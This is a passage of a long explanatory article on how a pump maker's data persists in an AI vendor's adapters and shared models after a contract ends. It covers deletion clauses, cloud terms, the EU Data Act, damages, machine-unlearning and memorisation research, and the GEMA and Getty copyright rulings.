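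For the adapter, the pump maker may not have to rely on a signature. AWS lets clients encrypt a custom model with a key they control, and withdrawing the key stops Bedrock from opening the model. Microsoft also offers encryption with a client's own key for models fine-tuned in its cloud. But if the vendor set up the account and manages the key, the pump maker still has to trust the vendor.

### Three ways to write the deletion clause

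A promise to "delete all customer data" may leave most of the learning in place, depending on how the contract defines the data. The parties could choose among these versions:

- **Records only.** The vendor deletes all records and documents that the client supplied, and all copies.
- **Derived data.** The vendor deletes the records and all data derived from them.
- **Weights and adapters.** The vendor deletes the records and all weights and adapters that it trained on them.

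| What the vendor holds | Records only | Derived data | Weights and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure records and manuals | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Passages in the retrieval index | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Embeddings in the retrieval index | Probably stays | Goes | Probably stays |
| Synthetic failure records | Stays | Goes | Probably stays |
| Adapter | Stays | Unclear | Goes |
| Shared model | Stays | Unclear, probably stays | Goes, if the vendor retrains |

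The records-only version works like a promise to delete only inputs and outputs. It requires the vendor to delete the copied passages from the retrieval index, but the vendor could reasonably argue that it may keep the embeddings because an embedding is not a copy of a document. The clause also leaves the adapter and the shared model in place.

Under the derived-data version, the pump maker has a good argument for owning the adapter, since the vendor computed B and A only from the pump maker's records. The vendor could reply that an adapter is software, not data. For the shared model, the vendor could again point to the 39 clients still paying for it, which would probably persuade a court. But Foley & Lardner describes letting a vendor claim that a trained model is no longer tied to its data as a common trap, because courts and regulators may disagree if the model still reflects sensitive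 patient information. The same reasoning could help a pump maker if the model can reproduce its manuals word for word.

If the clause names weights and adapters, the vendor can delete the adapter quickly. Aber Law Firm's *Few Thoughts on Machine Learning Agreements or AI Agreements*, written from the vendor's side, roughly proposes that both parties use the model during the term, after which the vendor destroys it but remains free to build future models independently.

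The clause is harder to meet for a shared model. With 40 clients on three-year contracts, about 13 contracts end each year. If only a quarter of those clients left, the vendor would still have to retrain about three times a year. The next section covers whether it could use a less expensive method. Most vendors with a shared model would probably refuse the clause, or offer to leave the pump maker's records out of the next version. That offer helps only if the vendor doesn't build the next version on the current weights.

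The version of the clause that covers weights and adapters also has a gap. The vendor could train the shared model on the adapter's answers, then argue that it never trained that model "on" the records. The pump maker would need a clause that also covers derived data and any model trained on a covered model's outputs.

### Who keeps an adapter built on someone else's model

The clause may also depend on a company that did not sign it. If the vendor built the adapter on a rented, closed base model, the model's owner keeps the adapter on its own servers, and the owner's terms limit what the vendor can promise.

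| Provider | Who may use the tuned model | Can the client take the weights? | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only the client | No copy promised | Client content within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions |
| AWS (2026), for Bedrock | Only the client | No, the terms prohibit extracting weights | The client can delete the model; AWS deletes remaining content after the account closes |
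| Microsoft, for serverless models | Only the client | No download | The client can delete the model at any time |

These promises of exclusive use are useful, but each provider makes them to its own client. If the vendor opened the account, "the client" in the table is the vendor, and the pump maker has only the rights in its contract with the vendor.

A client can get around this without a copy of the weights. AWS's encryption guide describes how one account can copy a custom model shared by another. AWS also lets customers transfer a whole account to another company, subject to AWS's requirements. So a vendor that kept the pump maker's adapter in a separate account could transfer that account to the pump maker, or share the adapter so that the pump maker could copy it into its own account. The pump maker would no longer depend on the vendor, though it would still depend on Amazon.

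An adapter is also usable only while its base model is available. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on 14 January 2027, three months after the announcement. Self-serve fine-tuning closes to new jobs eight days earlier, so a client that wants to train a replacement there has to start before then. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

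In 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let Google keep a client's tuning data so that it could retune when the supported models changed. When the client deleted the tuned model, Google also deleted the related tuning data. A client under those terms should export the data before deleting the model, or it may lose both.

According to ConductAtlas's July 2026 record of OpenAI's privacy terms, the company has kept fine-tuning files until the customer deletes them. The pump maker's vendor might easily forget such a file, so the exit clause should require the vendor to delete what it uploaded to other companies' systems.

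### The customer-specific knowledge layer

The vendor may have built more than adapters and shared models from the pump maker's data. Brown uses "customer-specific knowledge layer" for everything that accumulates between a client's data and the vendor's technology. Besides embeddings and retrieval indexes, the layer can include taxonomies, maps of how things relate to each other, workflows, and judgments about which sources matter.

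In the pump maker's case, the system might have learned that engineers at one plant write "weeping" where those at another write "leaking", that an old manual is wrong about one type of seal, and that two part numbers refer to the same bearing. The vendor could store all of this in ordinary tables instead of model weights, so that a person can read it and another system can import it. That probably makes it the easiest part of what the system learned to hand over, but a contract that covers only "customer data" and "vendor technology" may not mention it.

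Brown compares the client to a company that pays an independent contractor for software and assumes that it owns the copyright. Under US law it often doesn't, unless the contractor transfers the rights. But with a contractor both sides at least know what the deliverable is, while a client of an AI vendor may not know what is in the layer. That may be a reason to list the items in the contract. Morgan Lewis makes a similar suggestion for prompt libraries, workflows, retrieval indexes, embeddings and evaluation datasets. Evaluation datasets can be especially valuable to a client that is leaving, because it can use the same test questions to check whether a new vendor's forecasts are as good as the old vendor's.

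Large providers' definitions of the client's content can exclude parts of the layer. AWS's definition excludes information in metadata tags, access controls and rules for managing AWS resources. If the pump maker had used such tags to record which manuals to trust, a promise to return or delete its content wouldn't cover the tags.

### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU Data Act gives clients that want to switch cloud providers some rights regardless of their bargaining power. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025 to "data processing services", which include software that clients use over the internet. They would probably cover a vendor that sells forecasts this way. AWS has added a Data Act addendum to its terms and a separate addendum on switching in the UK.

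The Act limits the notice period to two months, after which the vendor normally has thirty days to complete the switch. The client then has at least thirty more days to retrieve its data before the vendor erases it. If the pump maker gave notice on 1 March, the switch would begin by 1 May and finish by 31 May, and the pump maker could fetch its data until at least 30 June. If thirty days is technically unfeasible, the vendor can take up to seven months, provided it explains why. The vendor may charge its costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that.

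The vendor has to hand over "exportable data", which is the input and output data, including metadata, that the client's use of the service generated directly or indirectly, alone or together with the vendor. It excludes anything protected as the intellectual property or trade secrets of the vendor or a third party. The failure records and past forecasts clearly qualify. The clicks with which engineers confirmed or dismissed alarms probably do too, and so might much of the knowledge layer, which the pump maker and the vendor generated together.

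The definition doesn't mention weights. The pump maker could argue that it helped to generate the adapter by using the service, but the vendor would answer that the adapter is its trade secret. The Act also covers "digital assets" that the client has the right to use independently of the contract with its old provider, but under the terms in the table above, the client's right to use a tuned model comes from that contract. The shared model would be even harder to claim, since it contains what the vendor learned from 39 other companies.

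The contract must list every category of the service's internal data that the vendor withholds to protect its trade secrets, and these exceptions must not impede or delay the switch. If the list doesn't mention adapters, the pump maker can point to the omission.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing these rules for services that a provider had adapted to a client's needs under contracts signed by 12 September 2025, and for smaller providers. A fine-tuned forecasting service might fit that description, so a pump maker with an older contract should check the current text of the rules.

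### If the vendor keeps using the learning

Suppose the contract clearly required the vendor, on 31 March, to stop using what the model had learned from the pump maker's data, but the vendor kept selling forecasts from the same shared model. The pump maker could ask for a court order, money, or both.

An order to delete the adapter would be simple. An order to shut down the shared model would harm 39 clients who did nothing wrong, and a judge might prefer to give the vendor time to retrain or to award money instead. The contract can also affect whether a judge grants an order. OpenAI's agreement includes an acknowledgment that money may not be enough after a disclosure of confidential information, but that acknowledgment does not cover misuse. Reciting the pump maker's manual to a competitor would look like a disclosure, but if the shared model only made better forecasts, the pump maker would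 have to argue for an order without that clause.

Damages for breach of contract normally put the client where it would have been if the vendor had kept its promise. Here they would cover the profits the pump maker lost because its competitors had better forecasts. The pump maker would have to show how much worse the shared model would have been without its records, that this difference won its competitors some sales, and that it would otherwise have made those sales itself.

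In the model with one weight, removing the 20-day record changes the forecast for a pump that vibrates at 6 by less than a day. A real model learns from many more records, and measuring what the pump maker's records contributed would mean retraining the model without them, which may no longer be possible. Even if it is, customers are unlikely to say they bought a competitor's pump because of slightly better failure forecasts. American courts require plaintiffs to prove lost profits with reasonable certainty, which the pump maker might never be able to do.

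English courts can also award "negotiating damages", the sum that the two sides would reasonably have agreed for permission to do what the defendant did. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court refused them to a company whose former co-owner had broken a promise not to compete, but accepted that they can be right for breach of a confidentiality agreement, because the claimant has lost control of something valuable. So a clause that limits the use of confidential records would give the pump maker a better claim to these damages in England than one that only bars the vendor from serving the pump maker's rivals.

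Even this sum is hard to work out. If each of the 40 clients pays $100,000 a year, the pump maker's 2.5 per cent share of the revenue is $100,000 a year, the same as its own fee. But the vendor would not have paid more for permission than it would have cost to retrain without the records. If retraining would have cost $60,000, the two sides in the imaginary negotiation would probably have agreed on less than that.

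American courts occasionally make a party give up part of what it gained from a breach. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used more river water than an agreement allowed, and the US Supreme Court made it pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million from Nebraska's own gains. The court stressed that Nebraska had knowingly risked breaking the agreement. The vendor's profits from the pump maker's records would be harder to isolate than the value of the extra water to Nebraska's farms.

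The contract may then limit how much the pump maker can recover for the losses it proves. OpenAI's agreement excludes liability for lost profits, except for a breach of confidentiality. Even for that breach, it caps liability at the fees paid in the twelve months before "the event giving rise to liability". If the vendor's contract had this wording and the vendor was still using what it had learned from the pump maker's data two years after the contract ended, the vendor might argue that the event was last month's use. The cap would then be zero, because the pump maker had paid nothing for two years. The pump maker would reply that the event was the vendor's failure to stop in April, or that knowing use was wilful misconduct, which lifts the cap.

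The parties can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance on a sum owed for each month of forbidden use. English courts enforce such sums unless they are out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. American courts generally ask whether the sum was reasonable, and are more likely to enforce it when the actual loss is hard to prove.

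## Taking a client's data out of a model, or keeping it separate

A vendor that promises to delete what its models learned has to remove both memorised passages and general patterns. It can search for a memorised passage of the pump maker's manual and check later whether the model still reproduces it. A pattern, such as the link between vibration and failure, is much harder to remove, because the other 39 clients' records show it too.

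### How much models memorise

A large general-purpose model is too small to store most of its training text. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) compares the two sizes for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each of its 15 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words) takes at least 17 bits, and each of its 70 billion weights takes 16, so the text is roughly 230 times the size of the model. The paper describes the weights as a compressed copy of the text with much of the detail lost. The next section covers whether the weights would count as a copy under copyright law.

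Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much training data a model can memorise. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by storing them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity, then began to replace details of individual examples with reusable patterns.

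Memorisation varies widely around these averages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. Repetition probably explains some of this. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the model Comma continued a passage word for word in 0.9 per cent of attempts if the passage occurred once in its training data, and in 48.5 per cent if it occurred ten times or more. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 26 passages. Still, a safety warning that the pump maker prints in every manual is probably much more likely to be reproduced than one line in a repair log.

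How much of a client's data can be extracted from a model also depends on how many times the vendor trains on it. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues extracted 60 per cent of the documents from a model deliberately trained for 100 passes over a small dataset. They extracted 1.6 per cent after three passes over a much larger collection of mathematical text, and 0.1 per cent from a model not trained on that collection. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports that, after a model received further training on a huge collection of Portuguese web pages, its output matched the original text for six consecutive words or fewer in more than 99 per cent of samples.

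Unlike a general-purpose model, an adapter may have plenty of room for its training data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters can store 2 to 3.4 bits per weight. The 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3 has about 17.5 million weights, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 4.4 megabytes, or some 2,000 pages of plain text. That is a rough ceiling, because the paper used far smaller models and trained them only to memorise. The paper also tested adapters on an ordinary task with secrets planted in the training data. After standard fine-tuning on correct answers, the adapter had stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit ones. After training by trial and reward it had stored none, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance and so was never rewarded for one. If the repair logs contain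 passwords or access codes, the pump maker should ask which training method the vendor uses.

Models can also reveal facts that are in no single record. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that estimate a statistic of the whole training set, such as a bank's loan default rate, in some cases just by querying the model. For the pump maker, the equivalent might be the share of its pumps that fail within a year. The pump maker's adapter is the most exposed to this, because the shared model mixes its failure rate with those of 39 other companies. The shared model has a different weakness, however. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) explains that fine-tuning a single model on data from several departments of one company removes the barriers between them, so a user may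 get information from records they have no right to open. The same would apply to 40 competitors sharing a model.

### Retraining without the client

The most reliable way to remove a client's data is still to go back to a saved copy of the model and train it again without the client's records. The result won't be identical to the model the vendor would have had without the client's data, because training involves chance, for example in the order of the records. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts unlearning as successful if training on the data and then unlearning it produces the same range of models, with the same likelihoods, as never training on it.

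Retraining costs money and requires the other clients' records. It also can't remove what the base model learned in its original training. If a dealer posted the pump maker's manual online and the base model's developer trained on it, the manual stays in the base model no matter how carefully the vendor retrains.

Even if the removal works, the result may disappoint the pump maker. In the one-weight model, removing the 20-day record changed the forecast by less than a day. The retrained shared model would still have 39 other manufacturers' records to learn from, so it might forecast almost as well as the old one. The pump maker's rivals would lose only what the model could learn from the pump maker's records and no one else's, perhaps how an unusual seal behaves.

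### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, which takes less computation than retraining a whole model. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. If somebody withdraws data, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

Suppose the pump maker's vendor has 40 clients with equal numbers of records and puts them into 20 shards of two. When the pump maker leaves, the vendor discards the model for that shard and trains a new one on the other client's records, which are 1/40 of the original total. Retraining a single shared model would use 39/40 of the total, so sharding cuts the work by a factor of 39.

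The saving depends on keeping each client's data together. If the vendor had scattered all the records at random, every shard would contain some of the pump maker's, and it would have to retrain all 20 models on what was left, which is 39/40 of the data again. This happens with surprisingly few records. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, give the expected number of affected shards, when *B* randomly placed records have to go from *S* shards, as

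*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*B*).

With 20 shards, removing 20 records affects about 13 shards, and removing 60 affects about 19. The pump maker has thousands of records. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is below three times the number of shards. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports that updating every shard takes about as long as full retraining.

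SISA also saves work within a shard. The developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each one, so it can restart training from the last copy saved before the withdrawn data was added. A vendor could put the clients whose contracts end soonest in the last slices.

Splitting the training data into shards can make the model less accurate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed data 4.63 times faster than retraining on a simple dataset of shopping records, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and difficult collection of photographs, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a pre-trained model reduced the loss to about two points, which is encouraging for a vendor that fine-tunes. But clients of a shared model pay partly for what it learns from the whole industry,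 and here no single model learns from more than two manufacturers. A rare fault that each manufacturer has seen once would appear only twice in each shard, and perhaps none of the 20 models would learn to recognise it.

Every question also has to go through 20 models instead of one. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models because it requires storing, retraining and running so many of them, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

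In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) avoid running a separate model for each client. They fine-tune a copy of the model for each client, add up the changes to the weights, and keep the combined model instead of the copies. To remove a client, they repeat its fine-tuning exactly and subtract the resulting changes from the combined model. In a test with 500 users' tweets, this took 1/250 of the compute needed to retrain on everyone else's tweets. Simple merging made the model much less accurate, so they also store a mask for each client, which picks out the weights that matter to that client and takes up 1/32 of the space of a full model. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

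With this method, the vendor has to repeat the client's fine-tuning to know what to subtract, so it needs the client's records. If it deletes them as soon as the contract ends, as an ordinary deletion clause requires, it can no longer remove what the model learned from them. The contract should have the vendor remove that learning before it deletes the records, or the vendor should store each client's changes to the model separately.

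| Method, for 40 equal clients | Share of the data to train on again | Records the vendor still needs | Storage, in full-size models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 39/40 | The other 39 clients' | 1 |
| 20 shards of two clients | 1/40 | One other client's | 20 |
| 20 shards, records scattered | 39/40 | The other 39 clients' | 20 |
| Merging with masks (Kuo and colleagues) | 1/40 | The departing client's | About 2.25 |
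| One adapter per client | None | None | 1, plus 40 small files |

Tavory and colleagues at Meta go further and replace most of the retraining with subtraction. A small part of their system, trained on about 0.5 per cent of the data, stays frozen and sorts inputs into bins. Each bin holds only totals and counts of prediction errors, so removing a record means subtracting its numbers. The method makes predictions and doesn't write text, so it might suit pump forecasts. One version came within two points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets, but it removes only a record's outcome, such as "failed after 20 days", and leaves traces of the vibration readings in the system. Another version removes the whole record but is somewhat less accurate.

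If a withdrawn record belongs to the frozen part, the system needs a full rebuild. The chance of this is 0.5 per cent for a single record and more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.995^1000) for a client withdrawing 1,000 records. A vendor could avoid such rebuilds by building the frozen part only from public data or its own data.

### Approximate unlearning

Because exact removal is so expensive, many researchers try to edit the finished model instead. The vendor starts with the trained model, the records to forget and usually some records to keep. One common method adjusts the weights to increase the model's errors on the records to forget, while continuing ordinary training on the records to keep. The resulting model does worse on the forgotten records, but there is no guarantee that it matches a model retrained without them.

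In the one-weight model, backward steps on the 20-day record would lower *w* from 4.9. The vendor should stop at 4.8, but it can only know that by retraining, which is what it wanted to avoid. Stopping too early leaves some of the record's influence in the model, and going too far damages the forecasts for everyone else. Backward steps don't always save much time either. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, one such method was only 1.5 to 6.5 times faster than retraining on small image datasets.

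Recent work has found that compressing a model can undo unlearning. Vendors often compress a model before putting it into service by rounding each weight to one of a few values, which makes the model cheaper to run. If unlearning changes a weight from 4.9 to 4.8 and the vendor then rounds to whole numbers, both values become 5 and the change is lost. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning changes a typical weight in a Llama model with 8 billion weights by about 0.000001, while the values in a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 apart. On average, only about one weight in 800 would end up at a different value. The same paper cites an earlier finding that 4-bit compression can bring back up to 83 per cent of the forgotten knowledge.

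*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a model. Models that passed the unlearning checks at 16-bit precision recovered forgotten content after 4-bit compression, though 8-bit compression did little harm. No method combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

It may be possible to make unlearning survive compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) accounts for compression during unlearning and reports much more durable forgetting. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method whose results mostly survive 4-bit compression. On a standard test with news articles, compression raised the method's score for word-for-word recall from 1.1 to 5.8 and its score for answering questions about the articles from 19.4 to 28.8 (lower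 is better for both). With books, neither score rose.

A client that accepts approximate unlearning should therefore insist that the vendor test the compressed model it actually runs. Even then, the evidence on unlearning comes mostly from news stories, books and invented facts. It gives some reason to hope that a vendor can stop a model from reciting the pump maker's manual, but much less reason to think the vendor can remove the improvement in its forecasts.

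### Output filters

A filter checks the model's answers without changing the model. The vendor gives the filter a list of protected passages, and the filter blocks or rewrites any answer that too closely matches one of them. A vendor can set this up in days, and it may be enough if the pump maker's main worry is that a competitor will see a page of its manual.

Filtering a model's output leaves what it learned in the weights. A paraphrase may get through, and a failure forecast contains no protected wording for a filter to catch. *ParaPO* (2025) describes filters as temporary safeguards that don't address the cause. Filters work only while the vendor keeps them on, and they do nothing if the vendor gives the weights to someone else. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that memorised books could be extracted from commercial models despite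 the companies' safeguards.

To recognise the pump maker's passages, the filter needs a copy of them or at least a set of digital fingerprints. If the vendor has promised to delete everything, the deletion clause would need an exception for the filter.

### Adapters, retrieval and differential privacy

What a model learns from a client's data is easier to keep separate from the start than to remove later, either with an adapter, as the last row of the table above shows, or with a retrieval index. But a retrieval index only finds existing passages. It can find the manual's section on leaking seals, but it won't detect from twenty years of readings that a certain vibration pattern comes three weeks before a failure.

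Unlike either of those designs, differential privacy lets the 40 clients learn from one another while limiting what a model can reveal about any one record. During training, the developer caps how far a single record can move the weights and adds random noise to each step. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so nobody can tell with confidence from the model that the record was there.

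Differential privacy's guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. For ten records the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the pump maker has thousands of records. The vendor could apply the guarantee to whole clients instead, but it would need enough noise to hide a fortieth of its data, and the shared model would probably learn very little. Differential privacy therefore works well for protecting a technician named in one repair log but poorly for protecting a company's know-how.

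Differentially private training doesn't delete a client's data from a model. Unlearning requires each record's contribution to be zero. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, differential privacy only makes it small, because a model couldn't learn anything if every contribution were zero. The noise added in training also makes models worse, which Yang and colleagues consider a reason not to use it for models that companies want to sell. But it does work against memorisation. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment on secrets such as credit card numbers in which differentially private training was the only effective defence of those tested.

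### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is the most developed attempt to build a shared model from parts that their owners can withdraw. It is a mixture of experts, in which some layers have several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which to use for each token.

The developers first train a public model on data that anyone may use. Each data owner then copies that model's expert blocks and trains the copy on its own machines, next to the frozen original, so that the copy learns to work alongside it. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router what its expert is good at. It sends the expert and the list to the developers, and the data never leaves the building. The output of a layer is

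y = Σ pᵢ Mᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ is the expert from owner *i* and pᵢ is the share that the router gives it. The sum covers only the few experts that the router rates highest. To remove an owner, the developers delete Mᵢ and its entry in the router. They don't have to retrain the rest, because nobody used that owner's data to train it.

Shi and colleagues tested this with a public model of 7 billion weights and used seven other datasets as stand-ins for private data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. On 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the combined model 52.4, a gain of about 24 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives 41 per cent. The best earlier way of combining separately trained models scored 47.6. The mathematics score rose the most, from 8.2 to 48.5. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

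The FlexOlmo paper also compares a smaller version of its model, with four datasets, to an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the combined data. The smaller FlexOlmo scored 47.8. The ordinary model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, which let it see all the data. Keeping the data separate seems to lower the score by a few points at most.

A version of the model with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary 7-billion-weight model, though it scored higher (52.8 against 49.8) after the same amount of training. The full model has 37 billion weights, 20 billion of them active at any time. Each extra owner adds a little over 4 billion, so a version for the vendor's 40 clients would have nearly 180 billion weights to store.

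The pump maker may have too little data for this design. Each owner in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens, far more than twenty years of failure records would contain. The vendor could train on the records many times, but that encourages memorisation. An expert module suits a publisher or a large hospital group better, though even for them Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training if the data is sensitive. With the mathematics expert included, they could extract 0.7 per cent of the documents they tried.

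An optional last step can make removal incomplete. In it, the developers tune all the router entries together on public text that resembles each owner's data. If an owner leaves afterwards, the other entries may still reflect its presence. A vendor that promises strict removal should repeat this step after each departure or skip it, which would lower the model's score by about one point (51.3 instead of 52.4). The developers also hold the expert as a file. They can switch it off, but nothing in the design prevents them from keeping a copy and switching it on again, so the owner still needs a contract that forbids this.

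### What a test can prove

A client that doubts its vendor can test the model by giving it the start of a passage from the pump maker's manual and seeing whether it produces the rest. A short match is weak evidence, because a good model can often guess the next few words of a text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a model on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar ones written later. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 per cent of the first group and about 1.8 per cent of the second, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation may have been good guessing. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

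They turn this comparison into a formal test. The pump maker would need some manual pages that the vendor never had, and would ask how probable the model finds the true continuation of each page. The test then calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen pages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen pages + 1).

If a page the pump maker gave the vendor scores higher than all 99 of its unseen pages, p is 1/100. A page the model had never seen would score this high only about once in a hundred times. If the pump maker tests 500 pages, about five would pass by luck, so one hit would mean little, but 60 would be strong evidence.

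To use this test, the pump maker should hold back some pages from the start and run the test before the contract ends, while it can still query the model. It also needs the model's probabilities, which the vendor may not want to disclose. A simpler precaution is to plant a few invented records, such as a part number that doesn't exist, before handing over the data. If the shared model later completes that number for someone else, it almost certainly learned it from the pump maker's data. Judging by the planted secrets in Tan and colleagues' experiment, this works best with an adapter or a small fine-tuning set.

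A negative result proves much less. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. An ordinary client would never see the rest of the memorised text. Morris and colleagues also predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average example was included. So the pump maker's manual may still be in the model even if the vendor says it has removed it and the model no longer reproduces it.

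A positive result can also mislead when the test is meant to show that removal failed. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models could sometimes complete passages that had been filtered out of their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies probably remained in the data. Either way, the pump maker's standard safety text may also be in a competitor's manual, so a properly retrained model could still produce it. The cleanest comparison is with a model that had the same training except for the disputed data, an approach that *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) uses for computer code. Only the vendor could build that model, and building it would mean doing the retraining.

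None of these tests can detect a general pattern. If the shared model warns of a failure three weeks ahead, it might have learned to do so from the pump maker or from any of the other 39. So it matters who has to prove what in court, which depends on trade secret law.

The vendor's records are therefore better evidence of removal than the model's behaviour. Inspecting the weights doesn't help because, as Bourtoule and colleagues note, different data can produce the same weights and the same data can produce different ones. They regard retraining from scratch without the data as a kind of certificate in itself. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that methods controlling which data a model is trained on offer verifiable guarantees. An auditor could check the list of files used in each training run and, for something as small as an adapter, repeat the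 run to see whether it produces the same weights. Kuo and colleagues explain that reproducing the weights requires the same software, hardware and random settings. The auditor would also have to check any models the vendor trained on the adapter's answers.

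## Copyright in the training material and in the weights

Unlike a contract, copyright also binds outsiders, such as a company that buys the vendor or gets hold of its model. The pump maker normally owns the copyright in the manuals and troubleshooting guides it wrote. The vendor may have a separate copyright in the weights. If the shared model contained the manuals, the pump maker could ask a court to stop the vendor from using the model or to have it destroyed, and could claim money. It would not become the model's owner or get a copy of it.

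Copyright does not protect facts such as the failure readings, so the dispute is mostly about the manuals and guides, and perhaps the longer repair notes.

### Whether the weights are a copy

In November 2025, a German court and an English court ruled a week apart on whether a model can itself be an illegal copy of its training material, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The German case was *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT produced large parts of them in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court I found that the models had memorised the lyrics. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and found the texts too long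 and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The Munich judges held that this includes a text that exists only as probabilities in a model's weights, as long as someone can make it readable again with technical help. Similarly, a compressed music file stores a song as numbers that a player can turn back into sound. The court ordered OpenAI to stop and held it liable for damages. OpenAI has appealed.

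OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which means analysing works by computer to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but held that it does not cover text memorised in the finished model. Unlike analysis alone, a model that can reproduce the lyrics interferes with the author's income.

The mining exception applies to anyone with lawful access to a work, as the vendor has during the contract, unless the owner has reserved the right to mine it. Under the EU directive's recitals, the owner of material that is not public can reserve that right in a contract. So in the EU, a clause in the pump maker's contract that bans training can also take away the vendor's mining exception.

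The English case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim over the training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, which left a claim about importing the finished model. English law restricts the import of an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it involved copying photographs, which would have infringed copyright if done in the UK.

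On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article", but held that an article that is not a copy cannot be an infringing copy. Stable Diffusion's weights were the product of patterns learned from the photographs and had never contained the photographs. She contrasted *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about devices that let a PlayStation run copied games, in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy because it briefly held game data.

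The courts reached different results partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could show the court its lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, while Getty's argument did not depend on the model storing any photographs. If the shared model recited the pump maker's manual, the pump maker could argue that the model contains a copy even under the English judge's test. But the courts also disagree about what weights are. The Munich court treats them as a medium that can hold a text, much as a disc can, while the London court treats them as the product of learning from the text.

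Neither judgment helps the pump maker claim copyright in general patterns the model learned. GEMA won because the models could reproduce particular lyrics, and the Munich court did not treat a model as a copy of everything in its training data. A better forecast of seal failures would not be a copy of the manual in either country.

Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal will not resolve every UK question about AI and copyright (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). For example, it cannot settle whether training in the UK infringes copyright, because Getty gave up that claim.

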